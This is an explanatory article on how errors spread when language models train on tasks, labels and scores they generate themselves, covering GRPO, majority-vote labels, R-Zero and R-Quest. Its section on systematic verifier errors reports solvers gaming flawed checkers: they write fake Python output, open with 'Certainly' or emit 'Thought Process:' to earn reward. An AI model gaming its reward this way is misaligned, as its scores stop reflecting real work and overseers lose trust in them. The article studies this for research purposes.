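# How errors in self-generated training experience spread and persist

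## How a model trains on tasks and environments it generates

In self-generated training, an AI model or a closely related model produces part of the material it is trained on: the problems, the environments in which it works on them, or the scores for its attempts. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text one fragment (a token) at a time. Developers first train them on huge collections of human writing, then usually train them further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. At first people wrote those tasks, but good new ones are expensive to write, and since about 2022 researchers have handed more and more of the work to the models.

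People have handed the work of creating training material over to models in stages. STaR (2022) used human questions and answer keys and had the model write only the reasoning, keeping whatever reasoning reached the right answer. Self-Instruct (2022) had the model write the tasks as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges such methods into five levels. At the lowest level, people supply a judgement for every training example. At the highest, the tasks, environments, scores and model all change together, and people set only broad aims and limits. Nobody has fully built the highest level, since published systems still rely on some fixed part, such as a programming language's interpreter or the rules of a game.

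When a model trains on problems it generates, a wrong answer key can alter the model that generates the next batch, whereas an error in a fixed collection doesn't spread to the other problems.

### One round of the loop

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. A policy is the rule that turns what the system has seen so far into probabilities for what it does next. For a language model, the policy is the network with its current weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A trajectory is the record of what the system saw, what it did, and what came back during one run. A reward is a number that rates the run or a step in it. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that actions from high-reward trajectories become more probable. It requires some way to produce the reward but no worked solution to copy, so it suits tasks that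 no person has solved in advance.

A round starts with the proposer, the model or role that writes tasks. Suppose it asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. The solver, the model or role that attempts the tasks, then makes several attempts, say eight, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. This question takes a single reply, but other tasks, such as booking a flight on a website, take many steps, and the solver needs a result after each one. The result can come from the real website or from a simulator, which is a program or another model that predicts what the website would have returned. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, treats the environment as a data producer that generates tasks and gives feedback on the agent's solutions.

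A verifier then scores each attempt, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The verifier may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a set of tests for a piece of code, a vote among the solver's own answers, or another model that grades the attempt. Training uses these scores to update the solver's weights and, in many systems, updates the proposer using a separate reward. Often the proposer and solver are the same network given different instructions, so each update changes both.

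Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the step from one round to the next as

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

where Π is the system, τ its trajectory and r the feedback. Their definition lets the feedback come from the outside world or from the system itself, for instance from its own confidence. The formula is the same in both cases. The behaviour over many rounds is not.

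### Learning from differences between attempts

Many of these systems turn scores into weight changes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's average replaces the second network that older methods train to predict how well an attempt should do, which saves a lot of memory.

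This saving has a drawback when all eight attempts earn the same reward. If all are right, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and the numerator is zero for every attempt. The numerator is also zero if all are wrong. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, or set the advantage to zero by rule, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that the rewards then contribute nothing to the update, so the weights change only if developers also use a separate penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

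How often all g attempts at a task score alike depends on the solve rate p, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. If the attempts are independent, the probability is pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. For eight attempts, this is about 1% at a solve rate of 0.5, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a solve rate of 0.05 wastes as many groups of attempts as one with a solve rate of 0.95.

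The waste is large in practice. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems of middling difficulty and found a collapse rate of 28 to 45% under plain GRPO. Across 245 training runs, the early collapse rate predicted final accuracy fairly well (R² = 0.617), but the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both quantities, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that collapse lowers accuracy. Better evidence comes from their remedy, which adds made-up reward values when computing the group's mean and standard deviation so that the advantages are no longer zero. It cut the collapse rate by 58 to 63% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between model performance and the share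 of problems on which every attempt fails, but a weaker model would have more such problems anyway.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) argues that a model can get stuck in a cycle where similar attempts earn identical scores, identical scores bring no correction, and the attempts stay similar. The evidence comes from a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, whose attempts became more alike after unusually long training on worked examples. During GRPO, its solve rate on test problems fell from 8.5% to 2.0% between steps 50 and 200. At 2.0%, the formula implies that 85% of groups provide no training signal. This share is calculated from an average over test problems, not counted from training groups, and because solve rates vary between problems, the true share at that average would be higher if anything. However, the model regained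 part of the drop by step 400, which is hard to explain if it had nothing left to learn from. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started at a solve rate above 35% and showed no collapse.

### What to reward a proposer for

A solver gets little training signal from tasks it almost always fails or almost always solves, yet the obvious rewards for a proposer encourage such tasks. If the proposer is rewarded for the solver's failure rate, 1 − p, its best task is one that nobody can solve, such as a contradiction or a question with a missing number. Language Self-Play, a published system, uses a game in which the proposer tries to lower the solver's reward, and that objective, taken alone, has the same optimum. If the proposer is instead rewarded for the solver's success rate, p, its best task is a trivial one, such as "what is 1 + 1?".

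The usual solution is to multiply the solver's success rate, p, by its failure rate, 1 − p. The product is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Rewards of this kind are called learnability rewards.

| Solve rate p | Chance that eight attempts score alike | Reward for failure, 1 − p | Reward for success, p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
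|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When scores are 0 or 1, p(1 − p) computed from a group of attempts is the variance of that group's scores. The proposer is therefore rewarded for the spread that the solver's update depends on. Aphale and Liu derive that, over many groups of g attempts, this variance averages p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is now the underlying solve rate. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives all groups with mixed scores the same total weight, so the solve rate matters mainly by determining how often a group has mixed scores.

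However, the proposer's reward depends on an estimated solve rate, and eight attempts give a poor estimate. If a hard but useful task has a true solve rate of 0.05, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, and the task then earns the same zero reward as an impossible one. The reward also doesn't measure variety, so a hundred rewordings of one problem that is solved in half of the attempts each score 0.25. Finally, calculating the reward requires knowing which attempts are correct.

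### Solve rate and agreement rate

Suppose a model generates a question asking how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by both. The correct answer is 41, but a solver that overlooks "but not by both" gets 47. If five of eight attempts give 47, two give 41 and one gives 53, the solve rate is 2/8, or 0.25. The agreement rate, the share of attempts that match the solver's most common answer, is 5/8, or 0.625. Many loops have no answer key, so they can compute only the agreement rate.

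Training often uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label, a model-produced answer that it treats as correct. If the pseudo-label is 47, the five attempts that gave this wrong answer each get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three, including the two that correctly answered 41, each get −1.29. The update then makes 47 more likely and 41 less likely. With a true answer key, 47 would get a negative advantage and 41 a positive one.

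The agreement rate is never below the solve rate, because the correct answer's share of the attempts cannot exceed the most common answer's share. The gap is widest when the solver is consistently wrong. If all eight attempts give 47 and the correct answer is something else, the agreement rate is 1 and the solve rate is 0. The choice between the two measures also changes what a proposer learns to write. In R-Zero, the proposer seeks questions that divide the solver's answers, as measured by agreement, but a question can divide the answers because it is hard or because it is broken. Without "from 1 to 100", the example question has no determinate answer, yet the solver's replies may well vary in just the proportions that a learnability reward favours.

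### Random errors and systematic errors

Verifiers with answer keys make mistakes too, and how much harm these do depends on their pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if the chance of misjudging an attempt depends only on whether the attempt is actually correct. Errors are systematic if that chance also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as a keyword or format.

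Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. If a verifier accepts wrong answers 20% of the time and rejects right ones 10% of the time, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and learning reverses only if that number falls below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, the score was 75.9%. But another model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where the arithmetic predicts only slower learning, and in a different study, flipping rewards on just 10% of individual attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

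Training can reinforce systematic errors in a verifier. If one attempt in a group happens to trigger a flaw, it gets a positive advantage, so later rounds contain more attempts like it and trigger the flaw more often. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws of this kind in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimals. When the checker accepted any reply containing the word "python", the solver learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the solver opened its replies with it but mostly still did the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled because the scores barely differed. Rejecting correct answers did far less damage. When the checker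 rejected those written in a certain format, the solver stopped using that format and caught up.

The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since even a flaw that was rarely triggered at first could lead to collapse. These experiments used small models, a single kind of task and artificial flaws, but the pattern also appears with verifiers that nobody deliberately made faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that gave credit for stock opening phrases. When a solver was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs became the two words "Thought Process:".

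The vote for 47 is a bad case by this standard because the error is systematic. The solver already produces the trigger in five out of eight attempts, so it doesn't need to find it by chance.

### Errors that return as input

Suppose a solver gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise. A majority vote among nine attempts then picks the wrong label 73% of the time. If training on such labels raises the wrong answer's share to 70%, the vote picks the wrong label 90% of the time, and at 80% it does so 98% of the time. Repeated training can therefore turn a slight bias into a near certainty without any new mistake. Training reinforces a right answer in the same way if it starts ahead, which helps explain why training on majority votes can raise accuracy for a while, and why Yang and colleagues report cases in which accuracy improved at first and collapsed later.

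An answer key that the model can't change breaks this chain. If a program stores the correct answer, 41, then 47 scores zero in the second round no matter how common the first round made it, and the mistake becomes rarer as long as some attempt still finds 41. A bad update still does damage, but it can't change the answer used to score later attempts. Yang and colleagues describe a verifier that reinforced its own errors in a system called SPELL. When it learned only from its own majority votes, it drifted until it labelled every output correct, and its scores could no longer teach the solver anything. SPELL limits this drift by checking the verifier's updates against rule-based results on questions with definite answers.

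Yang and colleagues also draw on the literature to classify the ways errors enter such loops, but they don't report how often each occurs. Difficulty is the easiest of these to see from the arithmetic of GRPO. Tasks drift towards the trivial or the unsolvable, and solve-rate estimates are noisiest early in training, when the proposer most needs them. Tasks can also lose variety as they concentrate on what the model already handles well. When a model simulates the environment, its mistakes enter every trajectory the solver collects there, and checking a generated simulator may take as much human effort as the simulator was supposed to save. Gupta and Joshi identify four ways errors enter scoring: wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the answer from the reply, defects in the checker, and access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. In a loop without an external answer key,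 the model also supplies the reference answers.

These routes can interact. When tasks, opponents or scoring change while the policy is learning (non-stationarity), updates become noisier, and a drop in reward may mean that the solver got worse or only that the tasks got harder. More seriously, a proposer and a verifier that learn from each other can settle on shared conventions that are wrong outside the loop, while the reward inside it keeps rising. Even a fixed verifier can become less reliable as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's. These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, and they note that no one has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much such audits understate the errors a policy can exploit.

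## R-Zero: questions chosen because the solver's answers disagree

R-Zero trains a language model on mathematics questions written by a copy of itself and scores its answers by majority vote, so it needs neither human-written questions nor an answer key. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematics for R-Zero because its answers are definite enough to compare and count. They use the count to reward the copy that writes the questions (the proposer), select questions for training and label them.

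### One round of R-Zero

Training starts with two copies of the same base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in following instructions. One copy becomes the proposer (which the paper calls the Challenger) and the other becomes the solver. From then on they have separate weights, and only one is trained at a time.

In the first phase, the solver stays fixed while the proposer learns. The proposer's instructions ask for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times. If p̂ is the agreement rate of the ten answers, the question earns

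reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

The paper calls p̂ the solver's "empirical accuracy", which is misleading. A question receives the full reward of 1 when five of the solver's ten answers match, 0.8 when four or six match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and 0 when all ten match. If all ten answers differ, the reward is 0.2, because the most common answer appears only once. A penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch, and badly formatted output receives zero. GRPO then updates the proposer for five steps in each round.

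The updated proposer next writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the unchanged solver answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match that label. The proposer is also instructed to give a final answer to each question, but R-Zero trains the solver on the pseudo-label instead.

In the last phase, the proposer stays fixed and the solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that passed. It makes five attempts at each question, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. The improved solver then scores the proposer's questions in the next round.

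Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best solver it could become. The bound is proportional to the variance of the solver's rewards, p̂(1 − p̂), so it is highest at p̂ = 1/2. But the solver is rewarded for matching the vote, so the variance measures how strongly a question can move the solver towards the voted answer, and it is just as large when that answer is wrong.

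### Early gains

Huang and colleagues tested four models on seven sets of mathematics problems. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had risen from 42.57 to 49.93. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.08 points, and two models derived from Meta's Llama gained 2.68 and 2.11. Scores on three general tests also rose, although the training questions were all mathematical. The 4B model's general average went from 26.34 to 31.15. These figures come from the paper's results tables and differ from those in the abstract, which gives the 4B model's gains as 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 on the general tests, rather than 7.36 and 4.81.

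Other groups obtained smaller gains. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) ran R-Zero for three rounds on the same 4B model, and the model's average score rose from 43.63 to 45.93. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the R-Zero paper, reported a rise from 46.17 to 49.10. The untrained model's score differs by up to 3.6 points between the three papers, more than the gain in either rerun, so differences in prompting and grading probably account for part of the original improvement.

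Higher scores are also weak evidence that the labels are good. When trained on labelled human problems, the 4B model averaged 50.55, barely above its result with R-Zero, even though many of R-Zero's labels were wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards. Training the proposer accounted for only part of the gain. When an untrained proposer wrote the questions, the 8B model gained 3.46 points instead of 5.08, and the 4B model gained 2.44 instead of 7.36.

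### The later decline

When Huang and colleagues ran further rounds on models of different sizes, every model eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the largest, with 4 billion, improved for three rounds and dropped in the fourth. The decline came later in larger models, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model much larger than 4 billion parameters would avoid it.

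The labels became less accurate over the same rounds. Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By that measure, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. In an appendix, they repeat the check with Google's Gemini as the judge and extend it to a fourth round.

| Round | Mathematics average, 4B model | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
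|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not reported | 42.2% |

With 200 questions per round, a fall from 79% to 63% is well beyond sampling error. The actual accuracy of the labels is less certain, because the two judges differ by 14 points in round three. Both checks also count a label as right when it matches the judge's answer, which makes sense only if the question has an answer. (The mathematics averages also come from the appendix, which is why round three shows 49.12 instead of 49.93.)

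Huang and colleagues argue that falling label accuracy can't be the whole cause of the decline. After one round, Gemini judged the labels to be about equally accurate for all model sizes, between 69.4% and 71.0%. The 0.6B model began to decline from there, while the 4B model kept improving until its labels were only 48.8% accurate, so there is no single level of label accuracy at which training turns harmful. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases. The comparison doesn't rule out that smaller models tolerate fewer wrong labels.

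Results were worse when the two roles shared weights. When a single 4B model both wrote and answered the questions, its mathematics average peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. The accuracy of its labels fell from 63.4% in round one to 32.6% in round three. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because a model that writes a question has the same biases when answering it. Two separate copies also start with the same biases, but training can make their biases differ.

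### Hard questions and invalid questions

The earlier question was about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. Suppose five of the solver's ten answers are 41, which is correct, and the other five contain various slips. Now suppose the proposer leaves out "from 1 to 100". Five attempts assume a limit of 100 and give 41, three assume a limit of 1,000 and give 401, and two say that there are infinitely many. Both questions have an agreement rate of 0.5, so both earn the proposer the full reward and pass the filter with the label 41. The solver learns to count correctly from the complete question, but training on the incomplete one teaches it to assume a limit that nobody stated.

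The reward's central weakness is that it encourages the proposer to write invalid questions as well as hard ones. An invalid question has no determinate answer because it is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, which keeps the proposer frozen and selects its questions by a similar score.

The evidence that R-Zero's questions become harder has this ambiguity too. When Huang and colleagues tested the solver from round one, its accuracy against GPT-4o's answers fell from 59% on the first round's questions to 47% on the third's. They concluded that the proposer had made the questions harder, but a growing share of invalid questions would also lower the score. The untrained base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the questions from rounds one, two and three, so its results don't show a steady rise in difficulty.

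Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement among the solver's answers often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that its label is unreliable, so filtering out such questions also controls quality. When they switched the filter off, the 4B model's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on the general tests. They attribute the drop to ambiguous and badly posed questions that the filter would have removed.

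But turning the filter off also lets in questions where eight, nine or ten answers agree. Training on these is mostly wasted, because at an agreement rate of 0.9, all five of the solver's attempts get the same score 59% of the time. The experiment can't separate that loss from the harm done by invalid questions. It also doesn't test whether the filter makes invalid questions less common.

Li and colleagues tested this directly. They took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, whether each was valid. Before filtering, the valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, it was lower still, at 27.64%. (They give the filter's range as 0.3 to 0.8, slightly wider than the three to seven matching answers in the original paper.)

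These two percentages show how strongly the filter favoured invalid questions. Filtering multiplies the odds that a question is valid by the ratio of the two pass rates:

valid odds after = valid odds before × (pass rate of valid questions / pass rate of invalid questions)

The ratio of valid to invalid questions was 39.5 to 60.5 (0.653) before the filter and 27.64 to 72.36 (0.382) after it. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.71, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

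If the retained questions are the ones among the 200 that passed, the only whole numbers that give 27.64% are 34 valid questions out of 123. The filter would then have passed 34 of 79 valid questions (43%) and 89 of 121 invalid ones (74%). With counts this small, the true ratio of the invalid pass rate to the valid one could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.3. That range is enough to establish that the filter passes invalid questions at a higher rate, but not exactly how much higher.

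The filter's upper limit probably explains much of this effect. As the solver improves, its answers to many valid questions converge, and R-Zero discards a question once eight or more answers agree. Answers to an incomplete question have no correct value to converge on, so their level of agreement is more likely to stay between the filter's two limits. The lower limit removes questions whose answers scatter completely, as Huang and colleagues intended, but the answers to many invalid questions scatter only moderately.

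Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol label a larger set of 2,240 questions from R-Zero's solver training sets. A question counted as valid only if it was self-contained and had an answer that a grader could check. Open-ended questions, questions with no solution and questions that the judge couldn't assess reliably all counted as invalid. By this strict definition, 1,317 questions, or 59%, were invalid. Contradictions made up 28.9% of the invalid questions, questions with no solution 27.5%, ambiguities 23.9% and missing information 13.7%. Some readers would accept "no solution" as a valid answer, but the distinction matters little for the solver if it habitually answers with a number.

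### How a majority vote confirms itself

Valid questions can receive wrong labels too, and training on these labels tends to entrench the mistakes. In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, and the solver gives the right one with probability p. The solver makes an odd number of attempts, K, of which C are right, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority.

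If the majority is right, GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of √((K − C)/C) and each wrong one −√(C/(K − C)). If the majority is wrong, the same formulas apply with the signs reversed. Adding up their effects, the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), change by an amount proportional to

+√(C(K − C))/K if the majority is right
−√(C(K − C))/K if the majority is wrong

The size of the change is the same whether C attempts are right or K − C are. What decides the average direction is therefore how often each split occurs. If c is more than half of K, the ratio of the two probabilities is

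P(c right) / P(K − c right) = (p/(1 − p))^(2c − K)

The exponent is positive, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds 1/2. With five attempts and p = 0.6, a three-to-two majority for the right answer is 1.5 times as common as one for the wrong answer, and a four-to-one majority is 3.4 times as common. At p = 0.4, the wrong answer has the same advantage. Training therefore moves accuracy towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. At exactly one half, neither answer has an advantage, but any small disturbance sends accuracy towards 1 or 0. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Co-RL* for GRPO without its usual limits on update size.

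R-Zero differs from this model in two ways. It takes each question's label from ten answers collected before the solver's training phase, so the label stays fixed throughout the phase. The threshold is still one half, because the stored label is more likely to be right than wrong only when p is above that value. More importantly, R-Zero writes new questions in each round, whereas the proof follows a single question indefinitely. A mistake can reinforce itself across rounds only if later questions require similar reasoning.

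The same process explains why accuracy can rise early in training even when some labels are wrong. Suppose a solver has p = 0.6 on 70% of the questions and p = 0.3 on the rest. A single attempt is right 51% of the time. If voting pushes p to 1 on the first group and to 0 on the second, accuracy rises to 70%, but the solver now always fails on the remaining 30%. Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an idealised version of their method, in which training raises the accuracy of a single attempt towards that of the initial majority vote. Their guarantee does not cover answers that the initial model could not produce.

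Taking more votes doesn't correct the label when the solver's most common answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues separate this error from errors caused by a small sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p. If p differs from one half by γ, the chance that a vote among m attempts misses the solver's true majority is at most e^(−2mγ²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. At p = 0.55, nine votes give the right label 62% of the time and 99 votes about 84%. At p = 0.45, they give the wrong label at those same rates. Wang and colleagues note that there is generally no way to tell which case applies without outside evidence.

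R-Zero's preference for difficult questions makes its labels less reliable. With two possible answers, the reward is highest when the solver's ten answers split five to five, which makes the label a coin toss. The filter keeps splits of five to five, six to four and seven to three, and rejects more lopsided votes, whose results would be least likely to change if the solver answered again. Rejecting them also removes questions that the solver consistently gets wrong, but if its confident answers are mostly right, the filter discards more correct labels than incorrect ones.

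Most mathematics questions have many possible answers, so the right answer can win the vote with less than half of the votes if it is more common than any single wrong answer. For example, a right answer that the solver gives 30% of the time leads if the errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, but one given 40% of the time loses to a wrong answer given 45% of the time. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, under idealised training with no sampling noise, a majority-vote reward concentrates all probability on whichever answer was most common at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and warns that training then exploits the reward if that answer is wrong. The filter's lower limit also matters when there are many possible answers, because a label can rest on three matching answers out of ten while another answer also has three.

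An invalid question has no correct answer. Training still increases the probability of the leading answer, so the solver becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer.

However, wrong votes may do less damage than one would expect from their number. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the weight updates that different rewards produce from the same set of answers by a small Qwen model. Majority-vote rewards differ from true ones only where the majority is wrong. These errors are specific to each question, so they push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel over a large batch. When the experimenters instead flipped the same share of rewards by a common rule, favouring short wrong answers over long right ones, the errors pushed the weights in similar directions. Cancellation could help explain how R-Zero's 4B model kept improving while about half of its labels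 were wrong. But errors cancel only if the questions are varied enough to make them unrelated, and by round five R-Zero's proposer was concentrating on a few types of exercise.

Li and colleagues judged 49% of the questions in round ten valid, a partial recovery from round five. On those valid questions, the solver's majority answer, which served as the label, matched a verified reference answer only 2.06% of the time. Invalid questions can't directly explain that figure because the calculation excludes them, but earlier training on them may have contributed by damaging the solver.

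### What repairing the questions shows

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The original set also had 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second set, keeping the branch of mathematics and changing the difficulty as little as possible. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on each set. The two runs performed similarly at first and then diverged. The final average over seven mathematics tests was 49.91 with the repaired set and 46.54 with the original set.

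Since the runs shared 60% of their questions, the gap of 3.37 points must come from the other 40% or from chance. But repairing a broken question changes more than its validity. Li and colleagues don't state where the labels for the repaired questions came from. If a stronger model supplied them, the repaired set had better labels too. Even if they came from the solver's own vote, that vote could now be correct, because the repaired questions have correct answers and the originals didn't. The repairs also introduced a stronger model's work into a method designed to work without one.

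The model averaged 46.17 before training, and training on the original set barely changed that. The 507 invalid questions may have cancelled out what the model learned from the 766 valid ones. Alternatively, 766 valid questions may have been too few to teach it much, and the repairs added 507 more. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment also used fixed training sets, so it measures the effect on a solver during one stretch of training, but not how that solver would then shape the next round's questions.

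### A solver trained to reject invalid questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, still rewards disagreement, but only on questions that pass a validity check. It also checks whether a question repeats others. The solver judges validity itself, after preparatory training on questions from R-Zero's first five rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled each of these questions as valid or invalid and wrote reference answers for the valid ones. Further reviews, some by people, removed answers that seemed unreliable. The training set had 802 valid questions and 1,141 invalid ones.

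During this preparation, the solver may give a mathematical answer or the word INVALID. It earns 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for other mistakes. The penalty is meant to stop the solver from rejecting every question.

Once the loop begins, the solver responds to each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses are INVALID, the question fails, and the proposer receives a penalty that grows with the share of INVALID responses. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times, and the proposer's reward is the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂. This reward is exactly half of R-Zero's, so only the check is new. The check also removes failed questions from the solver's training data. In each round, 10% of that data comes from the preparatory set, so that the solver doesn't forget how to reject questions.

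With R-Quest's penalty for invalid questions, 88% of the proposer's questions were valid in the first round, and the share stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round to the tenth. The penalty largely prevented the rise in invalid questions seen in R-Zero, which strengthens the case that R-Zero's reward caused much of that rise.

However, GPT-5.6-Sol both judged these questions and supplied the solver's initial labels. If it consistently marks some kinds of sound question as invalid, or misses some kinds of flaw, the solver will have learned the same errors and passed them on to the proposer. The measured valid share would then rise partly because the proposer had adapted to those errors. Benchmark scores avoid this problem because their reference answers don't come from GPT-5.6-Sol. Over five rounds, the best mathematics average was 49.10 for R-Zero and 51.02 for R-Quest with the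 validity check but no check for repetition. But R-Quest's solver also keeps practising on questions with trusted answers, which R-Zero's solver never receives, and this could account for part of the 1.92-point difference.

The check also doesn't fully separate hard questions from invalid ones. Suppose the solver cannot solve a question and assigns probability q to its being invalid. Rejecting it earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average, which is positive when q exceeds one third. In the preparatory set, 59% of questions were invalid, so rejecting whatever looks too difficult would often earn a reward. The test results are consistent with that incentive. On 297 questions held out from training, the round-ten solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%. These figures imply that it accepted only 59.5%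 of the valid questions, or 72 out of 121. Li and colleagues don't report whether the 49 it wrongly rejected were the harder ones. If they were, the proposer would lose reward for the questions the method is meant to produce.

A validity check also does not correct a wrong vote. R-Quest's majority answers were right on 54.69% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid in round ten, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero. Nearly half of R-Quest's valid questions still had a wrong majority answer or none that the graders could confirm.

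## R-Zero's later rounds: repeated questions that pass a diversity check

The solver learns little from even a valid, correctly labeled question if it has already trained on fifty similar ones. R-Zero's difficulty reward doesn't prevent such repetition because it scores each question separately, so Huang and colleagues added a repetition penalty that compares the wording of the questions in a batch.

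### A penalty based on wording

The penalty uses BLEU, a score from machine translation research that measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1. R-Zero treats 1 − BLEU as the distance between two questions and groups questions into clusters, merging clusters when the average distance between their questions is below 0.5. Each question then loses its cluster's share of the batch:

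penalty = questions in the cluster / questions in the batch

reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − penalty)

Suppose 40% of a batch consists of one type of question. If BLEU puts them all in one cluster, each question loses 0.4 from its reward, so one that splits the solver's ten answers five to five earns 0.6 instead of 1. If their wording varies enough to spread them evenly over twenty clusters, each cluster holds 2% of the batch and each question loses only 0.02, even though the mathematics is just as repetitive. That penalty is small compared with the difficulty reward, which changes by 0.2 when one more or one fewer of the ten answers agrees.

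The penalty can even encourage rewording. If two questions are of the same type and equally difficult, the one with rarer wording gets a higher reward, so GRPO makes such wording more probable. A new type of problem would also fall in a small cluster and incur a small penalty, but it might be too easy or too hard, whereas a reworded question is usually about as difficult as the original.

Light rewording isn't enough to escape the penalty. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give several phrasings of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" as an example of repetition that BLEU misses. But the version that begins "Find the number of ways to" and the one that begins "How many ways can you" have a BLEU score of about 0.63, so R-Zero would normally put them in the same cluster. A better example from the same paper is a pair of questions about painting a row of houses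 so that neighbours differ in colour. One has ten houses and three colours, while the other has twenty houses, ten colours and a mayor who assigns them. Their BLEU score is only about 0.2, yet the same formula, k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n houses and k colours, answers both. (The second question also asks for a "unique" colour for each house, which is impossible with ten colours and twenty houses, so it is arguably invalid as well as repetitive.)

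The penalty still helps. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the 4B model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, a larger drop than when they turned off the difficulty filter.

### Repetition rises while the penalty falls

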